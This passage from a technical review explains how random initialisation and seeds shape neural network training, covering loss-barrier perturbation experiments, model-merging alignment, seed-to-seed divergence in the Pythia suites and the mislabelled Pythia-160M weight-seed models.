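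In the last step, the output layer turns the shared direction into high scores for particular tokens. It holds one list of numbers for each token and scores the token by how well that list lines up with the final representation. If most representations point roughly the same way, the same few tokens repeatedly score highest. Across 100 untrained models, the token that lined up best with the average representation was also the one that most often scored highest in 76% of cases.

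This account may also explain why the LLaMA-2 design shows so little preference. Its MLPs multiply the activation function's output by a second random sum, which is as often negative as positive. For unrelated inputs, the products average to zero and the shared direction largely disappears. The two designs also differ in other ways, including normalisation, so this explanation would need a separate test. If it is right, the GPT-2 figures overstate the effect for the many newer models that use this kind of gated MLP.

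Some features of an untrained transformer are the same for every seed. The first token can attend only to itself, while the output at position i averages i positions and so has about 1/i of the variance at the first position. Li and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, the tendency of trained models to direct a large share of attention to the first token regardless of its content. They trained small LLaMA-2 models with the attention output rescaled by position to even out the variance. One version had almost no attention sinks, and its perplexity on the WikiText-2 test text was 21.02, compared with 21.33 for the ordinary model. The rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the result is more about the design of attention than the starting weights.

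### How much of the start training erases

Frankle and Carbin had argued in 2019 that a network's initial random weights matter. Their lottery ticket hypothesis held that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. In their experiments, these subnetworks did much worse when trained from new random weights. In larger networks, subnetworks often matched the full network only if they started from weights saved early in training instead of the original ones. Other researchers found that, for some ways of choosing the subnetwork, new random weights did just as well.

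*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measured how long the overall scale of a network's initial weights continues to affect the result of training. Its main experiment trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data. The initial weights had a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the experiment used 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5, five training methods, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. For each method and batch size, the study averaged test accuracy over the seeds and calculated the difference in accuracy between the best and worst values of σ. A large difference means the trained network still depends on its initial scale.

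With plain stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, that difference was 26.5 percentage points. Networks that started with the smallest weights reached 85% accuracy, while those that started with the largest stayed below 59%, although all of them fitted at least 99.5% of their training data. Extending training to 5,000 passes barely changed the results in a check that used only one seed. With the same batch size and initial learning rate, the gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon.

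Plain gradient descent could also lose its dependence on the starting scale. A learning rate of 0.01 with strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, cut the gap to 0.3 points. A standard recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images. It reduced the gap between the two extreme scales to 0.0 points and gave the study's best accuracy, 94.2%.

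The study explains these results with three measures of how much forgetting a run has accumulated. For K steps at a constant learning rate η, with batch size b and weight decay λ, they are

Kη²/b for batch noise,  Kηλ for weight decay,  Kη for Adam-like methods

The first two measures correspond to the slow loss of the imbalance a² − w² in the one-unit example, the first through finite steps and the second through weight decay. Plain gradient descent at the low learning rate reached only 0.0007 on the first measure after 300 passes and about 0.01 after 5,000, so the extra training hardly helped. On the second measure, a run that reached 0.94 still had a gap of 17.4 points, while one that reached 4.7 had a gap below 1 point.

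Language models are usually trained with the methods that reduced the influence of initialisation fastest in the study. DeepSeek's largest model takes about 350,000 steps at a learning rate of around 0.0002, which gives about 70 on the third measure. The image classifiers trained with Adam at a batch size of 128 reached about 94, if we ignore the gradual fall in their learning rate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study derived its measures from very simple networks and presents them as a guide rather than a theorem. It lists language-model pretraining as an important case still to test. Its classifiers were also trained on every image hundreds of times, while pretraining often makes a single pass through the data.

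A larger limit is that the study varied the scale of the initial weights and averaged over seeds. Two runs can both lose all trace of the starting scale and still order their hidden units differently or disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues followed individual seeds in language models and found that a weak trace of each model's initial preferences survived training. Their SeedPrint test uses this trace to identify related models.

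Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found that training gives different models internal activity of a similar broad shape. They measured how far apart different documents lie in that activity, and in how many directions the tokens within one document vary. For comparison, they replaced the weights inside the blocks of trained models with random ones, in 156 combinations of architecture, scale, method and seed. Most of these models squeezed the tokens of each document together when the random weights were small, and most blurred different documents together when the weights were large. Eight trained models from five families all fell in one small region between these extremes. In Pythia-1.4B, most of the activity in the later layers moved into this region between training steps 256 and 512. But both measurements ignore rotation,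 so they would not detect whether two seeds favour different directions.

The starting distribution can also have effects that appear late in training. *OLMoE* (2024) compared two language models whose initial weights were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. One used the full curve and the other excluded values beyond ±0.06, which removes about 0.3% of draws. The two behaved alike until about 450 billion tokens, when the model with the full curve began to diverge. Each model was trained only once, so the difference could also be partly due to the seed.

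## Changing one weight at the start of training

Training can erase the overall scale of the starting weights and still be very sensitive to their exact values. Kwok and colleagues measured this sensitivity by making one tiny change to a network's weights and tracking its effects to the end of training. They trained only small image classifiers from random weights, and they tested language models only in fine-tuning.

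### The experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. If the copies ended in the same low region of the loss, the noise after step k no longer affected which region training reached. ResNet-20, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, passed this test from step 2,000 of 63,000. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, passed it 20% of the way through. Copies made at initialisation passed only in the smallest network.

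In that design, new noise enters at every step, so the experiment cannot show how small a disturbance is enough. Kwok and colleagues replaced the continuing noise with a single disturbance:

1. Choose the initial weights, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train the network for t steps.
3. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic.
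5. Compare the two trained networks.

Without a perturbation, both copies ended with exactly the same weights, so any final difference must come from step 3.

The experiment used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of one extra minibatch, so it resembles an additional training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers drawn from the same kind of bell curve as the initial weights. In both cases, a perturbation of 0.01% moves the whole weight vector by 0.01% of its typical length at initialisation, rather than changing 0.01% of the weights.

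### The loss barrier

To compare the trained networks, Kwok and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. For networks with weights θ and θ′, the loss barrier is

B(θ, θ′) = max [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ], over α from 0 to 1

where ℓ is the loss and α sets how much of each network goes into the mixture. The last two terms subtract the loss one would expect from drawing a straight line between the two ends.

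Suppose two models have losses of 3.0 and 3.2, which average 3.1. If the model with averaged weights has a loss of 3.9, the barrier is at least 0.8. If the barrier is zero, the averaged model's loss is at most 3.1, so a developer can merge the two models into one that works about as well and costs no more to run. Models with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. The earlier pair of two-unit networks both compute |x|, but the barrier between them is 1 because averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0. Swapping the two units in one of the networks removes the barrier.

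A barrier of zero does not prove that the functions are the same, either. The earlier linear models with weights (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) have a barrier of zero on their one training example because the weights of every mixture also add up to 2. The two models still disagree on new inputs.

### Tiny changes to ResNet-20

In the main experiment, ResNet-20 trained for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and reached about 89% test accuracy. A batch perturbation of 0.01% at initialisation was enough to produce a large barrier on the training images by the end of training. Kwok and colleagues then applied this perturbation to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights, and found that changing a single weight out of roughly a million still produced a barrier.

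That change was well below the size of ordinary hardware noise. Two runs of a network like this one would therefore diverge even with every seed fixed if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. To prevent this, the arithmetic also has to match from the first step.

The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. The warm-up lasted 500 steps, so the network was becoming more stable while the learning rate was still rising. From halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

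The direction of the change mattered less at the start of training than later. Gaussian perturbations were generally less disruptive than batch perturbations, but at initialisation both led to high barriers.

Ordinary training is less stable than these results suggest because it adds new noise at every step. When Kwok and colleagues repeated the version with continuing noise, the barriers were at least as high as those from a single disturbance of comparable size.

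### Different functions or reordered units

Kwok and colleagues found that reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's did not reduce the barriers. They tested this because the barriers could have arisen from the two copies learning the same function with their units in a different order. To choose the new order, they used weight matching, an algorithm that pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights.

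They infer that the copies probably learned different functions, because weight matching did not lower the barrier between them at all. Weight matching usually lowers the barrier between networks with different random starts at least a little, even when better methods lower it further. They acknowledge that a better alignment that takes more computation might still remove the barrier.

Other measurements support this inference. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity in their last block, by a measure that ignores rotations. Averaging the outputs of two copies would gain nothing if they computed the same function. For ResNet-20, the averaged outputs gave better test accuracy when the copies' internal activity differed more. This pattern did not hold for vision transformers (transformers that classify images) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

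### Aligning separately trained language models

Failed weight matching is weaker evidence for transformers, because they have more symmetries than reordering units. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe two important ones. After a simple change to how the weights represent normalisation, one can rotate the whole residual stream without affecting the output by also rotating the weights that read from it and write to it. Inside an attention head, the scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so transforming one matrix and undoing the change in the other leaves the scores the same, much as (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same result in the model a·b·x.

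Theus and colleagues first applied weight matching, including a rotation of the residual stream, and then refined the alignment with gradient descent. At each step, they mixed the two models and adjusted the alignment to reduce the mixture's loss. The reorderings from weight matching stayed almost unchanged, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

Li and Shen (2026) extended this approach to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They also learned transformations inside the attention heads and adjusted both models instead of only one. The table gives the loss barriers between pairs of language models with the best learned alignment from each paper.

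| Pair of models | Source | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 design, 6 layers | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-14M | Li and Shen | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | Li and Shen | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-7B | Li and Shen | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

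The loss barrier between the two unaligned Pythia-160M models is 6.28. The models have perplexities of 71.19 and 64.09 (losses of 4.27 and 4.16), and the model halfway between them has a perplexity of about 36,100 (a loss of 10.49). The barrier is the halfway model's loss minus the mean loss of the other two, or 10.49 − 4.21.

For Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, weight matching made the barrier higher, but learned alignment removed more than 90% of it. A good alignment may therefore exist even when weight matching fails to find one. This weakens the inference about different functions more for transformers than for ResNet-20, because, as Theus and colleagues point out, simpler matching had already worked well on other image networks of that type.

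The low barriers are limited evidence that the models are alike. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a dataset called the Pile and the other on a version with duplicates removed, so the models differ in their data as well as by chance. Li and Shen also learned the alignment on WikiText and measured the barrier on WikiText test data. A mixture of 90% of one Pythia-1B model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of about 13, although both originals were near 17.7. Reordering and rotation alone cannot improve a model, so the procedure probably also tuned the mixture to WikiText.

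The averaged models still performed well below the originals on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the aligned average 64.4% and the unaligned average 35.5%.

### What makes training more stable

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with different training settings. A longer warm-up, lasting 20% of training instead of 2%, lowered the barriers. The single change that gave the most stability was using a network with 8 layers instead of 20 but twice the width. Combining this with the longer warm-up helped further, but perturbations at initialisation still produced barriers.

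The 8-layer network was both wider and shallower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives separate evidence that width helps. Merged models performed steadily better as the original models got wider, and eventually matched the originals' performance without any reordering of units.

The butterfly-effect paper is inconsistent about whether larger batches improve stability. Its main text says they do, but its appendix reports higher barriers with batches of 512 than with batches of 128. The main text and appendix also give conflicting accounts of whether weight decay helps. Both report that Adam was less stable than stochastic gradient descent, which could matter for language models, but the Adam experiment used the same small image classifier.

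### The comparison with chaos

In a chaotic system, a small difference d grows exponentially, to about d·e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is a positive constant. If the difference doubles at every step, it grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. A starting difference ten times smaller reaches the same size only three or four steps later.

Kwok and colleagues call the sensitivity of training a butterfly effect, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also almost indistinguishable, whereas under steady exponential growth a perturbation ten times larger would keep the weights ten times further apart. They do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that the growth is rapid for a very short period and then levels off.

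Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, observed a period of exponential growth under unusual conditions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognise handwritten digits, using the whole dataset for every step and a learning rate of 10. After they changed each weight by at most 10⁻⁸, the distance between runs roughly doubled at every step for about 30 steps and then levelled off. They found no exponential growth at small learning rates. Chaos in this strict sense can therefore occur in training, but a large barrier between the final networks is not enough to establish it.

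### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Pretrained networks are usually much more stable than random ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10, perturbing one near the start. For perturbations from 0.001% to 1%, the copies always ended about 40 units apart in weight space, but the barrier between them was 0.00, so they had stayed in the same low-loss region.

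More pretraining did not always lower the barriers, however. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. The versions had been saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tests of inference between pieces of text, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. On every task they tested, earlier perturbations led to higher barriers than later ones.

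Longer pretraining could also reduce the stability of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, when it was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The comparison used versions pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model too specialised to its original data, and so more brittle in fine-tuning. As evidence, they cite the longest-trained MultiBERT's lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. It scored 44% on QNLI, compared with 52% and 54% for the earlier versions. But QNLI has only two possible answers, so all three scores are close to what guessing would give. After fine-tuning, the longest-trained version was the most accurate, at 91% compared with 89% and 84%. The accuracy figures therefore give little support to the suggested explanation, although the higher barriers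 still need to be explained.

In the ResNet-20 experiments, pairs that ended further apart tended to have higher barriers between them. For BERT there was little or no such relationship, while the OLMo-1B results were more like those for ResNet-20.

### Perturbing a language model during pretraining

Pythia-160M was accidentally perturbed during pretraining, and Liu, Xie and colleagues have since perturbed other language models on purpose in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026). They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained one unchanged copy and one perturbed copy on the same batches, then measured how often the two copies' predictions differed. They did not measure the loss barrier or test changes to the initial weights.

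After a weight perturbation with a nominal size of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000, the two copies trained for 200 more steps. They then disagreed on the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions and on 16.2% of benchmark answers. When each copy continued 128 prompts by always choosing its most likely token, 0.8% of the continuations were identical. Their validation losses were nearly the same.

Predictions can change this much without affecting the loss because, in many of them, the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.201 to 0.199 and another token's rises from 0.199 to 0.201, the model's top prediction changes but the loss at that position rises by only 0.01. In generated text, the new token becomes part of the input for every later prediction, so one such change can alter the rest of the continuation.

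After 1,000 further steps, copies from the step 4,000 checkpoint disagreed on 1 to 1.5% of top predictions, compared with about 27% for copies from step 2,000. Across three seeds, the most sensitive checkpoint fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500.

Much of the difference between checkpoints may come from the learning rate. Over ten checkpoints in one run, the learning rate's correlation with the final difference between the copies' updates was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score designed by Liu and colleagues. Perturbing either of Adam's running averages had about as much effect as perturbing the weights, so an exact restart must restore those averages as well as the weights.

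A larger model that had already completed pretraining was less sensitive. Liu and colleagues continued training an OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights and applied similar perturbations. After 1,000 steps, the copies disagreed on 2.3% of top predictions, and 64% of their generated continuations were still identical. In a version that used Muon for most of the weights, switching to a different data stream changed 8.7% of top predictions, while perturbations changed at most 1.9%.

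Liu and colleagues also made the small model more stable by damping the updates during the most sensitive periods, partly through a lower learning rate. This cut the disagreement after the perturbation at step 2,000 from 35.7% to 0.83%, but raised the final validation loss from 3.92 to 4.03.

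## Fifty training runs of the Pythia language models

Perturbing one copy of a model shows how sensitive training is, but measuring how much complete runs of the same model differ from seed to seed requires many full runs. Most developers can afford to release only one. Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, also originally had one run at each size.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Together with the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. Each run trains on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English text, in 143,000 steps. Each saves 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The 45 added runs supply about 7,000 new checkpoints.

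In these runs, one seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, including which documents share a sequence.

The main precursor was *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released the BERT reproductions that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned. Its 25 runs use different seeds but a single model size, and only five have intermediate checkpoints. Another project released ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes. A third group trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each but did not publish the checkpoints.

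### What was stable across seeds

At each size, average benchmark accuracy was similar from seed to seed, apart from two runs of the 410-million-weight model. Accuracy also changed at similar times, barely moving for the first 1,000 steps and then improving quickly. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it fell again at every size except the largest, a known problem in small models. Four of the eight benchmarks were too hard for any model to do much better than guessing, so similar scores on them are weak evidence that the models are alike.

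Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity. On seven such tasks, the probes' scores rose at about the same point in every run. The score curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

PolyPythias concludes that the models' internal representations stay similar across seeds. However, each model had its own probe, so the probe scores show only that the same information is available in every run, not that every run stores it in the same way. The paper also compares the directions that the probes used, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

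### Individual answers

Models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, the original Pythia run, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 when two models agree on every question and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose each question has four options and both models choose each option equally often. They would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

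On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because the models were all choosing the same wrong answers before they had learned the task. Over the rest of training, agreement between runs hardly changed, even though each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers.

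At the two smallest sizes, 14 and 31 million weights, some of the disagreement may come from the training data. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, the official list of the models, lists versions trained on a deduplicated Pile in place of seed 0 at these sizes. The model card EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* confirms that the 14-million-weight model was trained only on the deduplicated text. An anonymous online note, *Pythia Paths*, traces the published seed-0 test results at both sizes to these models, whereas seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. If that is right, every κ at these two sizes compares models that differ in training data as well as seed.

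Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to small and unreliable tests rather than to real differences in bias.

### The two runs that went wrong

To find failed runs, van der Wal and colleagues used the four benchmarks on which models of every size did better than guessing. For each size, they flagged any seed whose score was more than two standard deviations from the average. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model met this criterion. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

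With only ten runs, this rule can miss failures, because bad runs widen the standard deviation used to judge them. Suppose eight runs score 50% and two score 40%. The average is 48% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the rule misses both bad runs because they are exactly two standard deviations below the average.

Comparing each run with the median avoids this problem. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) excludes any Pythia run whose loss on recent text is more than 0.01 per byte above the median. This leaves 6, 9, 10, 9 and 8 runs, from the smallest model size to the largest. The paper excludes six runs at sizes where the accuracy rule found no outliers. The threshold is strict, so some of these runs may be only slightly worse than the others.

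Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to detect failures from the weights alone. For every checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, training passed through the states in a simple sequence, but the two outliers took a different path and later returned to an earlier state.

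Normal runs of the 410-million-weight model went through a stage in which their weights became smaller and less varied. The two outliers never went through this stage, and their weight matrices instead began to stretch some directions of their input much more than others. This imbalance later collapsed, and accuracy dropped sharply at the same time.

The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so using it to stop bad runs early would save little computation, even though the outliers left the normal path long before their scores fell. The evidence is weak even for complete runs. At 410 million weights, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but that regression fits ten scores using five counts, and the two failed runs account for most of the variation. At 160 million weights, where no runs failed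 under the accuracy rule, the same method explained 3%.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of predictions

Benchmark answers show only which option a model ranks first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of different Pythia runs. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

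KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s) / q(s)), summed over every token s

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. In some context, run A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and run B gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Then

KL(A ‖ B) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

If the next token followed A's probabilities, B's average loss would be 0.116 higher than A's. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Swapping A and B gives a different value, about 0.154 for KL(B ‖ A).

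Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at each model size, so the doubt about the data used for seed 0 does not affect their results.

### Four phases of training

The divergence between runs went through four phases rather than simply shrinking as the models improved. These phases occurred at roughly the same training steps for every model size.

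| Phase | Steps | KL divergence between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | hardly changes | almost an even guess over the vocabulary |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | falls quickly | common tokens, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | rises quickly | tokens that suit the context, but differently in each run |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | falls slowly, mainly in larger models | tokens that suit the context, more alike across runs |

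In the uniform phase, different runs may give the highest probability to different tokens, but those probabilities are so small that the runs barely differ. The learning rate is also still very small. During sharp convergence, all the runs learn how often each token occurs in the Pile. Those frequencies are nearly the same in any large sample of the text, so the initial weights and data order make little difference.

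Sharp divergence is more surprising, because the loss of every run falls throughout. The two-token example shows how runs can diverge while their losses fall. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and both runs start by giving each token 0.5. Each has a loss of 0.69, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, run A reaches 0.9 and 0.1, while run B has reached only 0.7 and 0.3. Both are now closer to the correct probabilities, so their losses have fallen to 0.33 and 0.44, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.116.

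Fehlauer and colleagues note that reconvergence begins at about the same time as induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may make training more stable. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. However, step 2,000 is also around the end of the warm-up, after which the learning rate starts to fall. In Liu and colleagues' perturbation experiments, sensitivity closely followed the learning rate, so the schedule could explain at least part of the change. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected the earlier phases.

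Tests on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences showed broadly the same sequence. It may also hold for the MultiBERT models, which diverged and then slowly reconverged, but no one can check the two earliest phases because those models have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

### Larger models and common words

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged, and finished training about as far apart as they started, even though their predictions had improved greatly.

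The result for the largest size, 410 million weights, includes seed 3, one of the two failed runs. That run appears in four of the ten possible pairs of seeds and probably makes the models of this size look less alike than normal runs would. The failure is therefore unlikely to explain the trend towards agreement in larger models, which may be somewhat stronger than the figures suggest. The suite stops at 410 million weights, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

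The average also hides a large difference between common and rare tokens. When the next token in the text was common, the runs stayed fairly close after step 256 and ended closer still. When it was rare, they diverged sharply and finished further apart than at initialisation. The runs agreed much more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also more common, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions.

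A likely reason is that training corrects a model's predictions about rare words less often. The training data contains millions of examples of where "the" belongs, but perhaps only a few dozen of an unusual surname. The model's predictions around the surname therefore depend more on its other weights, which differ from run to run.

These results are compatible with the benchmark answers, where agreement between runs stayed flat after step 10,000. Two runs can move closer and still give different answers because, as in the perturbed models, a tiny difference in probability can decide between two nearly equal options.

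### Three models with the wrong label

A new seed in the main PolyPythias runs changes both the initial weights and the data order, so those runs cannot show which matters more. The release also includes six extra models with 160 million weights each. Three "data-seed" models are supposed to keep the initial weights of the original Pythia-160M but use a new data order, and three "weight-seed" models are supposed to keep the original data order but use new initial weights. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* recommends these six models for studying the two effects separately.

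In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered that the weight-seed models do not have new initial weights. They were studying how one model can pick up another's preferences from unrelated data. Preferences passed between the weight-seed models and the original much less well than they expected for such closely related models, so they examined the early checkpoints.

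Pythia-160M stores its weights in 148 arrays, of which 98 start with fixed values and 50 with random ones. At step 0, the random arrays of each weight-seed model differed from the original's by about √2 times their own length. That is what one expects of independent draws. For two unrelated lists of numbers a and b with the same length,

‖a − b‖² ≈ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 2‖a‖²

At step 1, however, the same arrays matched those of Pythia-160M exactly. Something had replaced the new weights with the original ones.

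This match could also have arisen if someone had uploaded the wrong checkpoint for step 1. Tang and colleagues ruled this out using the embedding matrix, which holds one row of weights for each token. Some rows at the end are unused because their tokens never occur in the data. These rows get no gradient from the text, and weight decay shrinks them all by the same factor, so they keep their initial direction throughout training. In all three finished models, the unused rows pointed in the same direction as those at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997, which showed that the models had been trained from the original Pythia-160M weights.

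### What the reset left behind

Between steps 1 and 2, the weight-seed models' updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original model's. With the same weights and data order, the updates should have been almost the same.

Tang and colleagues traced the difference to the running averages of gradients that Adam keeps. At the first step of the warm-up, the learning rate is zero, so the weights do not move, but Adam still adds the gradient to its averages. In the weight-seed models, that gradient came from the new random weights. The reset then restored the original weights but left the averages unchanged.

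That leftover gradient had a large effect on the next update. With β₁ at its usual value of 0.9, Adam's average of the gradients after two steps is

m = 0.09 · g₁ + 0.10 · g₂

where g₁ is the leftover gradient and g₂ is the one calculated after the reset. Nearly half of the average therefore came from weights that the model no longer had.

Tang and colleagues tested this explanation on a small set of weights that are exactly zero at step 1 and whose gradient they could calculate directly. They predicted how these weights would move if Adam had kept the gradient from step 0. The predicted and actual updates had a cosine similarity of 0.997 in all three models.

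In Adam's running average, an old gradient's contribution shrinks by a tenth at each step, so less than 1% of the leftover gradient remained after 50 steps. Yet by step 143,000, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed models, which were trained on the text in a different order. This fits the finding that changing a single initial weight can lead an image classifier to a different solution.

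The leftover gradient may not have caused all of that distance. Tang and colleagues note that numerical effects also make the models differ, and their attempts to repeat the original run suggest that these effects can be large.

### Repeating Pythia-160M

Tang and colleagues trained new models because the released ones could not be used to isolate the effect of initialisation. Two of the new models, wc1 and wc2, use new initial weights and the original data order. The team also trained Pythia-160M again with its original initial weights and data order, once with the old version of the training program (Rerun1234) and once with a newer version (Modern1234).

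| Models with 160 million weights | Initial weights | Data order | Other differences from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds 1 to 3 | new | new | none reported |
| Data-seeds 1 to 3 | original | new | none reported |
| Weight-seeds 1 to 3 | original | original | leftover first gradient, numerical effects |
| wc1 and wc2 | new | original | 8 GPUs instead of 32 |
| Rerun1234 | original | original | 8 GPUs instead of 32 |
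| Modern1234 | original | original | 8 GPUs instead of 32, different learning-rate schedule |

Using fewer GPUs changes how the program divides each batch and the order in which it adds up the gradients, which changes the rounding. Rerun1234, which repeated a run on different hardware, developed much like the original in Tang and colleagues' tests. But preferences passed between it and the original only about as well as between models that had the same initial weights but were trained on the 300 billion tokens of text in different orders.

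Tang and colleagues later found out why Modern1234 was more unusual. The old and newer versions of the program follow different learning rate schedules even when the listed settings are identical. Both lower the learning rate to 0.00006, but the old one gets there around step 115,000 and then holds it, while the newer one keeps lowering it until step 143,000. The newer schedule therefore has a higher learning rate for the second half of training, and the rates over the whole run add up to about 6% more. The unused embedding rows are also evidence of this difference. Weight decay shrinks them in proportion to the learning rate, so their final size depends on the total learning rate of the run, and they had shrunk more in the models trained with the newer program.

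### Studies that relied on the labels

The mislabelling affects studies that used the weight-seed models to measure the effect of initialisation. It does not affect the main results of van der Wal and colleagues or of Fehlauer and colleagues, which come from the ordinary seeds.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, are one example. They score each training example by how far its update moves the model towards its final weights. If θ* stands for the final weights and θₜ for the weights at step t, the contribution of one batch is

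‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

which is positive when the update brings the model closer to where it will end. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, literary texts were relatively more helpful early in training, and scientific and technical texts later.

Nishida and colleagues then used the six extra models to test whether initialisation or data order affects these patterns more. The patterns were very consistent across the weight-seed models and varied somewhat more across the data-seed models, mainly because of one run. The researchers suggest that data order may matter somewhat more than initialisation.

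All six models started training from the same weights, so that comparison does not measure the effect of initialisation. It compares models trained on data in different orders to models trained on data in the same order, so the second group should vary less. The result is evidence that data order has some effect.

Runs with the ordinary seeds, which change both factors, separately support their broader finding that the pattern over time is similar from seed to seed. At 160 million weights, seeds 0, 1 and 3 all gave similar results. At 410 million, seeds 0 and 1 did, but seed 3, a run that had failed, did not.

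*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used nine variants of Pythia-160M to check a temporary dip in accuracy during training, and counted three of them as having new initial weights. The dip appeared in all nine. Three of the other six were ordinary seeds, so the conclusion that the dip survives a change of initialisation still holds, but the evidence comes from three new sets of initial weights rather than from six models.

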